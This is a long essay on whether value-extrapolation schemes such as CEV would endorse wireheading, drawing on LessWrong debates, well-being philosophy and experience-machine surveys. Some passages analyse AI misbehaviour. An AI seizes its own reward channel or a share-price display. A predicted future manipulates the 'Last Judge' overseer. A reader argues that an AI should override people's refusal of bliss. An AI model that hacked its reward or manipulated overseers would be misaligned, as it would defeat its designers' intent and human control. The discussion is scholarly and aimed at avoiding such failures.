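Yudkowsky argues that goals far simpler than CEV, such as making people happy, would leave out most of what people care about. He pictures human motivation as a sum of many parts, U₁ + U₂ + U₃ + ..., perhaps up to U₂₄₅. If programmers copied only the first ten into a machine, it would pursue those and disregard the other 235. It might protect people from every harm but take away their liberty, as the robots do in the story "With Folded Hands".

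A longer list would not solve this. The philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake includes life, consciousness, activity, health, pleasure, happiness and about 25 other entries. Yudkowsky thinks even this list is incomplete, and that the only way to complete it is to study human minds. A fixed list would also preserve the moral mistakes of whoever wrote it. In an example on Arbital, the ancient Greeks build a superintelligence and instruct it to maximise glorious deaths in battle. CEV was meant to let people discover such mistakes.

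Pleasure is on Frankena's list, and CEV doesn't settle in advance how much weight pleasure gets compared with the rest. That depends on what people would value under extrapolation, so a designer who chooses CEV hasn't ruled out wireheading.

Whether extrapolated values would endorse wireheading largely depends on which changes in a person count as extrapolation. Yudkowsky does not want the AI just to predict what civilisation will think in a thousand years, partly because by then everyone might have "accidentally blissed themselves out" while modifying their own brains. On Arbital, he lists three valid directions of change: knowing more facts, considering more arguments, and knowing oneself better, with some increase in self-control. A change of mind is supposed to count if it comes from learning something, but not if it comes from an electrode rewiring the brain.

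### The argument for wireheading

In 2010 the LessWrong contributor who hoped that AI would put everyone into permanent bliss met a lot of resistance. Wei Dai asked the people who said they did not want wireheading how they could know, since they had never tried it. In a reply, Kaj Sotala describes Dai as suggesting that a friendly AI might tell us that we would prefer wireheading if we knew what it felt like. Sotala had at first taken Dai to mean that people would approve of wireheading after experiencing it, and he corrected this after Dai objected. The two claims are easy to confuse, and some replies work against only one of them.

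Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Extrapolation gives people more knowledge.
2. Full knowledge of an experience includes knowing what it feels like.
3. Anyone who knew what maximal pleasure feels like would want it.
4. The system acts on that want.

If all four are true, a system that extrapolates people's values produces the same outcome as one told to maximise their pleasure. Dai offered this only as a possibility. He did not think wireheading was necessarily the best experience available, and said nobody understood pleasure and preference well enough to decide.

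The first step is true by definition, since "knew more" is part of CEV. The others are open to challenge.

### What it takes to know a feeling

Dai defended the second premise with a comparison to pain. A man who has never felt much pain might agree to a year of torture in exchange for an extra year of thinking and doing things. Most people would say he was making a mistake, and reading about torture might not correct it. Someone who has never felt extreme pleasure could similarly be underestimating how good it is.

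One reader answered that he avoided wireheading for the same reason he avoided heroin: it would change what he wanted, hugely and irreversibly, so he could not learn what it was like without being changed. Dai replied that an AI could get this information without changing the real person, because it would not have to stimulate him. But the system would still have to simulate the experience in its model of the person, and it uses that model to determine what the person wants. If stimulation would leave a real woman craving more, an accurate model of her would show the same craving.

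A comment on an article that the LessWrong user crazy88 co-wrote about CEV in 2013 describes a procedure that might avoid this. The AI builds an accurate model of how someone decides, separates her basic values from her beliefs, replaces the beliefs with its own better ones, and runs the model again. If D is her way of deciding, V her values and B her beliefs, her present choice is D(V, B) and her extrapolated choice is

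D(V, B*)

where B* are the corrected beliefs. A woman who reaches for a glass of bleach that she thinks is water would leave it alone under B*, and nothing in V has changed.

Learning how a pleasure feels may not fit this pattern. If she can learn it only by having the feeling, and the feeling changes her values from V to V′, the result is D(V′, B*). The argument for wireheading works only if D(V, B*) favours it. Critics of the argument already believe that bliss changes people, so a model that favoured wireheading only after V had become V′ would not support the argument.

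Perhaps the woman does not need to feel the pleasure to judge it. *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern's survey of the philosophical literature on judging lives, reports that Anton Tupa, who wrote a doctoral thesis on the subject, doubts that knowing what something is like adds anything to an evaluation. Tupa thinks an ideal judge could assess a life from facts about it. On this view, the woman would know all that mattered once she learned that the pleasure was greater than any she had felt, how long it would last and what she would give up for it. The second premise would then be false, or at least unimportant. Dai's torture example counts against this view, because the man who accepts the torture might know every fact in the medical textbooks and still underestimate how bad it would be.

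### From knowing to wanting

Sotala's main reply is to the third premise. Since the brain produces wanting and liking through partly separate systems, great pleasure need not create a desire for more. A surgeon could in principle wirehead a patient so that she enjoyed every minute but still wanted it to stop. Whether the patient wanted it to continue would depend on how the surgeon designed the procedure, not on how good it felt.

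Sotala also considered an AI that adds only a memory of wireheading to its model of a person. He expected the person's preferences to stay the same. Someone who refuses wireheading already accepts that it would feel a thousand times better than anything else, and the memory would store the same information in a different form. The memory would change her mind only if the AI also attached new emotions or motives to it.

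This is a good reply to the word "anyone" in the third premise, but the argument would still work if most people chose the pleasure once they understood it. In addition, the separation Sotala relies on is between pleasure and an immediate motivational pull, whereas CEV depends on considered judgement. Someone who feels no craving for a holiday can still decide, remembering the last one, that another would be worth having.

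He then turns to the claim that people would endorse wireheading afterwards. An "anti-wirehead" would be someone rewired to feel excruciating pain and to try to stay in that state. If the pain stopped, she would do everything she could to get it back. She would endorse her pain, but hardly anyone would conclude that she had been wrong to want to avoid it before the rewiring. If rewiring can make people approve of anything, their approval after wireheading is very weak evidence in its favour.

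A hedonist could object that the two cases differ, because the wirehead's approval fits how she feels and the anti-wirehead's does not. They do differ in this way, but the hedonist is then relying on the pleasure itself and no longer needs anyone's approval. Whether pleasure alone makes a life good is a separate dispute. The anti-wirehead example is also a weak objection to Dai's actual suggestion, which concerns what people would want before being wireheaded.

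Sotala concluded from this that people cannot be wrong about what they want, only about what they will like. Several readers thought this went too far. One gave the example of a man who refuses sushi until a friend talks him into trying it, then loves it and eats it all the time. It seems natural to say that he was wrong to refuse, and on the surface the same would be true of someone who resisted wireheading and then loved it. Another reader pointed out that the man wrongly expected sushi to be disgusting, whereas someone who refuses wireheading correctly expects to enjoy it immensely. That person is more like the committed vegetarian in another example from the discussion, who is forced to eat beef and likes it so much that he can't stop, although it distresses him. It would be odd to say that his earlier refusal was a mistake.

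The sushi reply works if people who refuse wireheading have made no error at all. But they might correctly predict that it would feel good and still be badly wrong about how good. Suppose a woman compares lives by giving a weight w to pleasure and the rest of the weight to everything else she cares about:

score = w × pleasure + (1 − w) × everything else

Her w is 0.3. Her present life rates 60 for pleasure and 70 for everything else. She expects life under the wire to rate 100 for pleasure, and it rates 0 for everything else.

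| What extrapolation does | Present life | Life under the wire |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 67 | 30 |
| Corrects her forecast of the pleasure from 100 to 250 | 67 | 75 |
| Raises her weight on pleasure from 0.3 to 0.7 | 63 | 70 |

In the last row the extrapolation has changed her values, as the beef changed the vegetarian's appetites, and critics can fairly say that this is not what she wants. In the middle row her values are the same and she has only learned a fact, so her volition favours the wire in the same sense that Fred's favours box B. Dai made this point to a reader who insisted that he already accepted that wireheading would be as good an experience as possible, replying that the reader did not yet know how good that was.

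The middle row assumes that she keeps caring about additional pleasure however much she has. If pleasure could never count for more than 200 with her, it could add at most 60 to the score, and the wire would never beat her present life. The same reader suggested that his own concern for happiness might level off in this way. Dai thought this quite possible but did not know. Sotala doubted that knowing exactly how great the pleasure would be would sway many people, although he allowed that it would sway some, and nobody has evidence about how many.

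The argument also relies on only one piece of the knowledge that extrapolation would add. A commenter on *Why no wireheading*, another LessWrong discussion, asks whether people would change their minds after learning everything relevant in neuroscience, psychology and morality, along with the courses of action open to humanity. The extrapolated woman would know what bliss feels like, but she would also know what it is like to raise a child or finish a proof, and would understand what she would give up for the wire. That knowledge could strengthen her refusal, but it could equally show her that the things she was protecting were less rewarding than she had believed.

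### What a fully informed person would advise

In *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill used informed preferences to rank pleasures. He held that some pleasures are better in kind than others, and that people who have experienced both can tell us which. His test compares one pleasure with another because he was a hedonist, and Sumner (1996), in *Welfare happiness ethics*, counts him among the classical ones. Mill expected competent judges to prefer the pleasures of the mind to those of the body. When people seemed to prefer the bodily ones, he suspected that they had already lost the capacity for the better kind. A judge who had spent months wireheading might have lost that capacity too.

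Later accounts define a person's good by what they would want with full information. The difficulty, in crazy88's example, is that someone who wants to see a film would do well to look up the times, but a fully informed version of them already knows the times and has no wish to look. The philosopher Peter Railton therefore proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what their informed self, acting as an adviser, would want their actual self to want.

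*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* argues that knowledge destroys the desires it is supposed to serve. Nobody wants to watch a film they know by heart, for example, and a hunter who learned enough might care only about abstract mathematics. A reader replied that under CEV the extrapolated selves judge what the present self should want, not what they want for themselves, and that people often recommend films they have no wish to see again. An extrapolated self who had known maximal pleasure could therefore crave it and still warn others against it, as some former addicts do, or she could recommend it.

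Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. In crazy88's account, Sobel starts by claiming that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one life may leave a person unable to judge another fairly. The adviser would therefore have to live each possible life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel objects that suddenly remembering a life may be very different from having lived it, and that the process might drive the adviser mad. He also doubts that a person has only one such adviser, since the informed versions of her at 20 and at 60 might disagree.

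Wireheading fits Sobel's second claim well. Suppose the adviser remembers a year of wireheading and a year as a teacher. If the bliss makes everything else seem dull, she will favour wireheading. If teaching has left her unable to value a life in which she does nothing for anyone, she may reject it. Her verdict could depend on which year affected her more, and there may be no neutral position from which to compare them. Sobel's last objection is that an adviser used to perfection might judge an ordinary person's life so limited that the person would be better off dead. A milder form of the same bias would be enough to make the adviser recommend wireheading for everyone.

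In an article, crazy88 tries to save CEV with a parliament, an idea adapted from Bostrom. The AI models many versions of a person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, and lets them vote and trade with one another. None of them has to live every life, so the problems with amnesia disappear. But no member can compare their life with all the others, and the objection about perfection remains. The result would also depend on which versions are included, since a parliament in which most members had spent years in bliss would probably vote for more of it.

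Another defence is that Sobel demands too much. *Against utilitarianism* traces much of his case to the assumption that the ideal judge must never make a mistake, a standard no ethical system could meet. Stephen Campbell, whose master's thesis the survey discusses, is content with rough comparisons between pairs of lives, like those people make between flavours of ice cream. This seems right for an AI that only has to do reasonably well. Random errors might well cancel out over many comparisons, but the error that matters here, always favouring the more intense experience, would not.

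Connie Rosati, who named these views "Ideal Advisor theories", makes a different objection to them. Norlin (1995), in a review of her *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, reports her principle that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. If full information would turn someone into a person with quite different concerns, it is unclear why she should take that person's advice. Rosati adds that people's ideals about what kind of person to be may conflict with their present motives. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that ideals can count among a person's motives. CEV does much the same with its clause about the people we wish we were. The extrapolation must therefore include a person's wish never to become a wirehead, although another person's ideal might be perfect contentment.

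In a passage that *Against utilitarianism* quotes, the philosopher David Enoch questions idealisation by comparing it to checking the battery in a watch. Checking makes sense because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch made it three o'clock by showing three, no reading could be wrong and the battery would not matter. Similarly, there is a reason to prefer a person's informed wants if they are better evidence of something independent. If her wants are what make things good for her, it is less clear why the informed ones should take priority. crazy88 replies that CEV is a method for finding out what people value and does not claim to define it. On that view, errors in the method are tolerable, but people can't assume wireheading is good for them merely because the method selects it.

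### Three safeguards in CEV

The fourth premise is that the system would act on an extrapolated desire for bliss. Because CEV acts on agreement, it would not be enough for a few people to have this desire. If half of humanity would choose wireheading and half would strongly refuse it, the system would have no mandate to wirehead everyone, though it might allow it for those who wanted it. Yudkowsky was writing six years before Dai's suggestion, but three of his replies to other worries are relevant to it.

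Yudkowsky noticed that people who distrust coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) tend to imagine it choosing something horrible and then say "Yuck". He answers that CEV extrapolates from the part of a person that recoils from the outcome, not the part that imagined it. If nearly everyone shudders at a warehouse full of motionless, grinning people, the system will take that reaction into account. It would also check whether a person wants a given desire to count before working out what their volition favours, so it could leave out a craving for stimulation just as it would leave out a hatred the person didn't want to count.

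This reply assumes that the disgust would survive extrapolation, and some disgust does not. Yudkowsky notes that most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. The contributor who welcomed universal bliss thought that the dislike of wireheading was a similar leftover, useful while people had to master their environment to survive and pointless once an AI did that for them. If so, a better-informed person would lose it. The system can rely on this disgust only if people would still feel it when they knew what they were rejecting, and under the third premise they would not.

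The second safeguard is that a predicted "no" should count for more than a predicted "yes". Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that humanity's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. As an extrapolation becomes more distant, muddled or uncertain, its power to cause changes should fade faster than its power to prevent them. A prediction that our distant future selves would regret bliss could therefore easily block it, while a prediction that they would love it could not easily justify imposing it.

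The appeal of bliss, however, needs no explanation, unlike that of cheesecake, so the distance between a present person and a future self who wants it might be fairly short. A future self could also present the case for bliss as a veto on all further suffering. Yudkowsky's rule gives some protection here, because a veto needs little agreement only when it rules out a narrow range of futures, and a ban on suffering would rule out nearly all futures.

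A more serious weakness is that he partly withdrew the rule. Two days after writing it, he added a passage to the same 2004 essay that distinguished CEV as a starting procedure for finding out what people want from CEV as a "Nice Place to Live". He put the rules about influence under the "Nice Place to Live". They might still appear in the starting procedure, but only if they did not make it too hard to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better. A sufficiently strong agreement might therefore change the whole system, including the rule that makes it heed objections.

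As a last safeguard, Yudkowsky considers appointing a Last Judge, a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and return one bit, 1 to proceed or 0 to stop. The judge could not edit the outcome because, he argues, programmers who could do that would be taking over the world. On Arbital, he suggests putting the judge, a volunteer, in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that the programmers learn nothing else about the future.

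A judge who saw the warehouse of grinning people would presumably answer 0. But Yudkowsky is certain that something in even the best future would horrify people today, as parts of the twentieth century would have horrified people in the eighteenth. The judge therefore could not tell from shock alone whether humanity had grown wiser or collapsed into bliss. The judge could also wrongly approve a predicted future if it contained things that manipulate whoever looks at it, a hazard that Arbital mentions. Dai's question also applies to the judge, who may reject maximal pleasure out of ignorance if they have never felt it, but may no longer be impartial if they have.

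The programmers also could not keep adjusting the system until the judge approved it. Yudkowsky would allow them about three attempts. On Arbital, he warns that after a dozen attempts, the version that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

### Small steps and different routes

The extrapolated person might come to accept wireheading gradually, rather than in a single choice between ordinary life and bliss. A LessWrong reader argued against Sotala that wireheading has no sharp boundary. In the reader's view, most people would welcome a slight improvement in their mood, the next improvement would then look attractive, and someone one step short of total bliss would see plainly that the last step was worth taking. The reader concluded that refusing at the outset was neurotic, and that an AI would be right to cure this refusal as a doctor cures depression.

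The example can equally be an argument against trusting extrapolation. Suppose the woman who puts 70 per cent of her weight on things other than pleasure loses two percentage points of that weight with each improvement. No single step bothers her much, and each new version of her approves of the next, but after 35 steps the weight is zero. She can trust the person she would like to be without trusting every later version, because each version's approval of the next does not mean that the first would approve of the last.

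Yudkowsky anticipated some of this. He describes people who become wiser, redefine wisdom and then extrapolate again, and he says the system should track their growing distance from where they started. It could then compare each stage with the original woman as well as with the stage before. But somebody has to choose how much distance is too much. A limit strict enough to stop her at the tenth step might also have stopped a slaveholder's conscience from developing into one that most people today would consider decent.

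A better defence is that none of her 35 steps should count as extrapolation, because each one alters her brain directly without teaching her anything. This follows from the three directions of change described on Arbital. But the same entry also imagines people with a greater ability to modify themselves. Once the modelled woman has that ability, she can choose to take the steps herself, and they become part of what she would do if she were the person she wished to be. Yudkowsky concedes that greater self-control raises further questions about which parts of a person should control the others.

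Another reader in the 2010 discussion pointed out that intelligence is not a single quantity and that people can learn things in many orders. Someone who studied neuroscience before moral philosophy might end up with different values from someone who did the reverse. If the paths diverge, the extrapolation has a large spread, and CEV should do little beyond what everyone would accept. That would normally protect people from wireheading, since bliss would be only one outcome among many. It would protect them much less if bliss were easy to enter and nobody who entered it ever wanted to leave. Many paths would then end in bliss, and the system could wrongly treat that convergence as agreement.

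A commenter on *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* came close to defending this. They imagined humans designing a paradise for dogs by removing the dogs' urge to dominate one another and teaching them more complex pleasures. The dogs would probably not complain. Another reader warned against treating "would not complain about after the fact" as though it meant "would willingly choose".

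### Armstrong's concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on inferring people's preferences from their behaviour, uses "value extrapolation" differently. He asks how an AI should extend a concept to situations unlike those in which it learned it, rather than starting from what people would want if they knew more. The AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) gives two examples. An AI may know what "mass" means and then discover that the world obeys special relativity, or it may have learned to recognise hot dogs and then see a new combination of sausage and bread.

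The concept of mass illustrates why this is difficult. At everyday speeds, an object's resistance to acceleration seems to be a fixed property of it. Near the speed of light, physicists can use "mass" for a quantity that stays constant or for one that grows with speed. Both fit all the ordinary measurements, so those measurements alone can't determine which one should be called mass.

"Happy" has the same problem. An AI might learn the word from pictures and descriptions of people at weddings and on holiday, who smile, feel good and have lives that are mostly going well. Those examples don't show which of the three the word refers to. Someone whose face is paralysed in a smile may not feel good or be living well, and someone with a perfect electrode may feel good without their life going well. An AI that noticed these differences could look for more information before it acted, but one that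 had settled on a single meaning without considering the others would go ahead.

*Value extrapolation vs Wireheading* (Armstrong, 2022), a conference talk with Rebecca Gorman, applies value extrapolation to wireheading in machines rather than in people. It presents an AI that takes over its own reward channel and shows how value extrapolation can counter this. The same reasoning applies to an AI that runs a company and learns its goal from the share price. Seizing the display that shows the price fits the training signal perfectly, and so does making the company more valuable. The AI has to recognise that these are different goals and that its designers meant the second.

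Almost everyone agrees about which goal the designers meant in the share price example, and would agree that the paralysed face is not happy. The person with the electrode is a harder case, because a hedonist and a critic of hedonism could accept all of the AI's training examples and still disagree about whether she is happy. Armstrong's method could reveal this disagreement before the AI acted, but the AI could not learn from the examples which of them was right.

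## Whether a life of pure pleasure would be a bad outcome

Calling wireheading a failure assumes that something besides pleasure matters. If hedonists are right, someone who spends her life with an electrode that gives her perfect pleasure has missed nothing of value, and a machine that gave everyone such a life would have benefited them greatly. Most philosophers think hedonists are wrong, and for decades the reason they usually gave was Robert Nozick's experience machine thought experiment.

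### Nozick's experience machine

Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines a device that can give people any experience they want. The user floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, and she thinks and feels that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. She picks two years of experiences from a large library, then spends ten minutes or ten hours outside the tank choosing the next two. While inside, she does not know she is in the tank. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay out. Nozick asks whether anyone should plug in for life.

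Nozick expected most readers to refuse to plug into a machine that could give them any experience they wanted, and he gave three reasons. People want to do things as well as have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and the question of whether somebody who has floated in a tank for years is brave or kind has no answer. Finally, they may want contact with something deeper than a world that other people designed.

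The argument against hedonism can be put in three lines:

1. If a life is good for someone only because of how it feels, nobody has a reason of self-interest to refuse the machine.
2. People do have such a reason.
3. So something other than how a life feels makes it good.

The evidence for the second line is that people do not want to plug in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains that this is not proof, because most people also value wealth, yet someone who does not care about wealth is making no mistake. The argument has to be that people care about reality for its own sake, and that the best explanation is that reality is good for them. Hedonists can answer by finding a better explanation of why people care about reality.

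In 1989 Nozick also objected to judging a life by its total happiness. If only the total mattered, a life that grew steadily happier would be no better than one with the same total that grew steadily less happy. Most people would prefer the improving life, for themselves and for their children, and would give up some happiness to get it. His objection applies to Kahneman and colleagues' formula, which ignores the order of moments.

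Nozick also insisted that connection to reality matters whether or not people desire it. If he is right, someone who loses that connection in a machine has lost something that matters, even if the machine also removes her desire for it.

### How a wirehead differs from a machine user

Someone in the experience machine has a rich mental life, full of conversations and setbacks, but almost all of it is false. A wirehead in the pure case has a single overwhelming feeling and need not believe anything false, so complaints about deception don't apply to her. But if she lies still all day, she does nothing and shows no character, and her experience is much poorer than the machine user's. A person who thinks that a good life consists entirely of experiences, but needs many different ones, could therefore accept the experience machine but reject wireheading.

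Muehlhauser (2011) uses a version closer to wireheading in *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*. Scientists offer to connect your brain to a machine that gives you maximal pleasure for the rest of an abnormally long life, then to launch you and the machine into deep space so that nobody can interfere. Most people he asks decline. One reader would probably have accepted a private simulated world, but doubted that a single unvarying pleasure could be the greatest possible.

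A milder wirehead, such as a woman whose implant keeps her delighted while she works and sees friends, still lives in the real world. But her feelings no longer fit events, since she is as happy at a funeral as at a wedding. Nozick wanted a life to which happiness is "a fitting response", whereas she would be happy whatever her life was like.

### What people choose in surveys

Nozick did not test his guess about his readers. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) gave a version of the original story to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them preferred reality. Many had reasons that the story rules out. For example, about a third of those who refused doubted that the machine would work properly, and some said they had responsibilities to other people, although in the story everyone can plug in.

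Felipe De Brigard suspected status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for leaving things as they are. In an experiment published in 2010, he asked 72 undergraduates to imagine that they had been in a machine all their lives. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's account, a man comes to the door, apologises for the mix-up and offers to unplug them. One group learned nothing about their real lives. Another learned that in reality they were in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

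De Brigard's story makes the machine the status quo, so it may only reverse the bias. Weijers tried to remove the bias with a story about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose the machine or reality for good, and he will forget having chosen. Students had to say what was best for Boris himself, leaving aside his family and friends.

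*Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017) kept Boris but made both lives equally happy. Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill that changes how people feel without changing what they perceive. Inglis (2021) asked people at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is attached to a machine that gives constant, heroin-like pleasure but no simulated world. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) returned to the original choice, gave it to American adults, and varied what their families had done.

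| Study | Respondents | Option offering pleasure or simulation | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 2014 | 79 students | Enter Nozick's machine | 16% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | 24 students | Stay in, real life unknown | 46% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | 24 students | Stay in, real life in prison | 87% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | 24 students | Stay in, real life rich in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers, 2014 | 77 students | Boris takes the machine, which is more enjoyable | 55% |
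| Rowland, 2017 | 81 online workers | Boris takes the machine, which is equally enjoyable | 10% |
| Hindriks and Douven, 2018 | Survey participants | Enter a machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven, 2018 | Survey participants | Take an experience pill | 53% |
| Weijers, 2018 | 140 US adults | Enter a machine | 42% |
| Weijers, 2018 | 101 US adults | Enter a machine after family and friends have entered theirs | 68% |
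| Inglis, 2021 | Participants at a Chinese university | Attach everyone to pure pleasure | 5% |

People most often quote the prison result as evidence of status quo bias, but it is poor evidence, because even someone who cared a great deal about reality might stay in a pleasant simulation to avoid prison. The fairer comparison is with the group who knew nothing about their real lives. Just over half of them wanted to leave, which differs from the Monaco group's result by one student.

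More people, 59 per cent, chose to stay when De Brigard stressed that life outside would be nothing like the life they knew. Basil Smith, a critic of his experiments, got 71 per cent with a similar story and a more varied sample. But in these stories, anyone who leaves also loses everyone they have ever known. When Weijers asked respondents to imagine that their families and friends were already in machines of their own, the share who would plug in rose from 42 to 68 per cent. So some of what looks like attachment to reality, or to the status quo, is attachment to particular people.

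Weijers's slides divide the gap of about 40 percentage points between Nozick's story and Boris's into three steps. Removing distracting details accounts for 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and giving the stranger a past split between the machine and reality for another 12. Choosing for a stranger may also weaken status quo bias, so the full effect of that bias is between 12 and 24 points. This effect is large but does not account for all of the original refusal. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds risk aversion as another possible cause.

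Philosophical expertise doesn't seem to make these judgements much more reliable. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (Löhr, 2018) found that philosophers were only slightly more consistent than laypeople across versions of the thought experiment. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the laypeople had misread or resisted the scenario. One philosopher, for example, objected that they could not ignore their husband and son.

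Some preference for reality remains after allowing for the biases. A person can think that reality is good in itself and still send Boris to the machine because it offers so much more pleasure. When Rowland's experiment made happiness equal, 73 of 81 people chose reality. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland offered no option for "equally good". It also objects that choosing reality here sacrifices no pleasure, so even someone who is 99 per cent sure of hedonism should choose it in case hedonism is false. Rowland replies to the first objection that only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference, but the second still limits the result. The experiment shows that people give reality some weight, and Weijers's version suggests that a large gain in pleasure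 outweighs it for about half of them.

The pill is closer to a mild form of wireheading than the machine is, because it changes feelings directly while the person still experiences the real world. About half the participants would take it, and 89 per cent would take another pill that improved their abilities. Hardly anyone wanted Inglis's future. The two studies differ too much to compare directly. Inglis asked about everyone at once, which may bring in moral objections, and some people may have pictured her machine as boring or squalid. Still, the results fit the idea that many people will accept artificial good feeling until it displaces the rest of life.

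### How often people choose what they expect to make them happiest

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked 2,699 people which option they would choose in everyday decisions, and which they expected to give them a happier or more satisfying life. The respondents were patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell. One of the 13 scenarios was a choice between a job that pays $80,000 a year and allows seven and a half hours of sleep, and another that pays $140,000 and allows six.

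The two answers agreed 83 per cent of the time on average, and expected well-being predicted choices far better than any other single factor. But people also gave weight to a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status. Agreement was lowest in scenarios designed to resemble decisions that students considered important in their own lives. When one option paid more, people were more likely to choose it than to expect it to make them happier.

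The choices were hypothetical, and some disagreements must be careless answers, although the researchers surveyed some people twice and their main results held up. A machine that always picked the option with the higher expected well-being would overrule about one choice in six. The other five give little support to wireheading, because in ordinary life the happier option usually also brings sleep, friends or interesting work, and nobody in the survey had to give up everything else for a feeling.

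Judgements about other people's lives are similarly mixed. *Happiness and well-being* (Kneer and Haybron, 2024) tested a case much like Nozick's, in which a cheerful man does not know that his family and friends despise him. Participants rated his life before and after learning the truth. The man's good mood affected the ratings far more than the deception did, even when the question was whether he had a "good life", whereas Nozick thought that few people would call such a life wonderful. The deception still lowered the "good life" rating more than the rating of how happy he was.

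In *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues described the life of a painter called Richard, varying his happiness, his success, or whether he had ever wanted to paint. All three affected how well people thought his life had gone for him, and happiness had an especially strong effect. Ordinary people therefore seem to think that happiness matters most but is not the only thing that matters. A critic of hedonism can accept that view, but it may not be enough to show that wireheading is bad, because someone who puts enough weight on happiness might think that a very large gain in it makes up for losing the rest.

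### Whether what people value is good for them

Yudkowsky defended caring about more than happiness in a 2007 essay, "Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)". The futurist Gregory Stock had predicted pills that would supply the joy of scientific discovery better than science does. Yudkowsky replied that such pills were probably possible and that he would make sure never to take them. In his view, a discovery has its full value only if someone really makes it and also enjoys it. He reasons the same way about freedom, and cares whether people reached a happy state by their own efforts or because someone else arranged it.

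Muehlhauser supports this with brain research on wanting and liking. He explains that the signals for both can travel through the same brain cells, which may be why people mistake one for the other and think they want only pleasure. He concludes that programming an AI to maximise pleasure is not enough to make it safe.

One of his readers pointed out that the research refutes the claim that people desire only pleasure, but not the hedonist's claim that only pleasure is *good* for people. A smoker can desperately want a cigarette that does her no good, and perhaps people want truth and achievement in the same way.

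Several hedonists have tried to explain why people would value things such as contact with reality if only pleasure were good. Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that pleasure shapes all our desires, even those that seem unrelated to it. On this account, people want contact with reality because it has generally made them happier, so their reluctance to plug in is not independent evidence that reality is good. An experiment that Muehlhauser cites counts against the claim that pleasure shapes every desire. Rats that had never lacked salt, and so had never found very salty water pleasant, showed the brain activity of wanting it the first time they tasted it while short of salt. They could not have learned this desire from earlier pleasure. Silverstein could make the weaker, plausible claim that pleasure shapes many human desires, but then some of our attachment to reality may have another source.

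Roger Crisp explains, without relying on a theory of motivation, why we would expect people to believe in many separate goods even if pleasure were the only one. People who pursue pleasure directly often get less of it than people absorbed in a game or a book, and people enjoy such activities more if they believe them to be worthwhile in themselves. A reader of Muehlhauser's essay suggested an evolutionary version, in which people may distrust imaginary pleasures because their ancestors needed some protection against losing themselves in pleasant daydreams.

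Explanations of this sort can also be used to question the value of pleasure. Natural selection made sugar taste good because sugar kept animals alive, not because the taste had any value. A hedonist can answer that we feel the goodness of pleasure, so it is not just a belief that evolution might have given us. David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to end suffering, similarly argues that the awfulness of agony is part of the experience, so nobody could fully understand agony and remain indifferent to it. This is a good reason to think that pleasure and pain matter, but it does not show that nothing else does.

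To reach the stronger conclusion, hedonists need a principle that rules out the alternatives. Bramble's *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* relies on the "experience requirement", the claim that something can benefit or harm a being only by changing how its experiences feel. If this is true, a husband who never learns of his wife's affair is no worse off because of it. Bramble accepts that result, but many critics think it proves the requirement false, and neither side has found a neutral way to settle the disagreement.

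Theories that base welfare on desires face the same problem. Some people want to enter the machine, and on a simple desire theory, entering would be good for them. In *The Experience Machine*, Bramble (2016) therefore questions the common view that Nozick's case is a problem only for hedonists.

### Pearce and Gómez-Emilsson on better forms of bliss

The LessWrong contributor who welcomed universal bliss wanted every mind at its maximum all the time. Pearce prefers what he calls gradients of bliss. He would raise the whole range of people's moods, so that their worst moments would feel better than their best moments do now. Good and bad news would still move people up and down within the new range. If someone's felt utility varied between 70 and 100, a drop to 70 when she touched a hot stove or heard that a friend was in trouble would still prompt her to act. Someone fixed at 100 would have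 no such signal and might neglect herself, as the rats at the lever did.

Pearce tentatively predicts such a future in LessWrong comments that he collected on HedWeb as *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014). He thinks most people who care about preferences would accept a higher range if the change were safe, intelligent and cautious, which he calls a big "if". He also warns that a superintelligence guided by classical utilitarianism might convert people into "utilitronium", matter arranged to contain as much welfare as possible. He adds that people who expect a sudden leap in machine intelligence and don't want to be converted might regard classical utilitarians who build AI as a severe danger.

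Gradients of pleasure would address the worry about neglect, but a maximiser would have no lasting reason to keep them. If the woman spends equal time at every level between 70 and 100, she averages 85. Once a machine could protect her from hot stoves, it could raise that average by keeping her at 100. Pearce's future is therefore stable only if people value responsiveness for some reason other than pleasure, or if the system cares mainly about preventing suffering and does not try to add the last 15 points.

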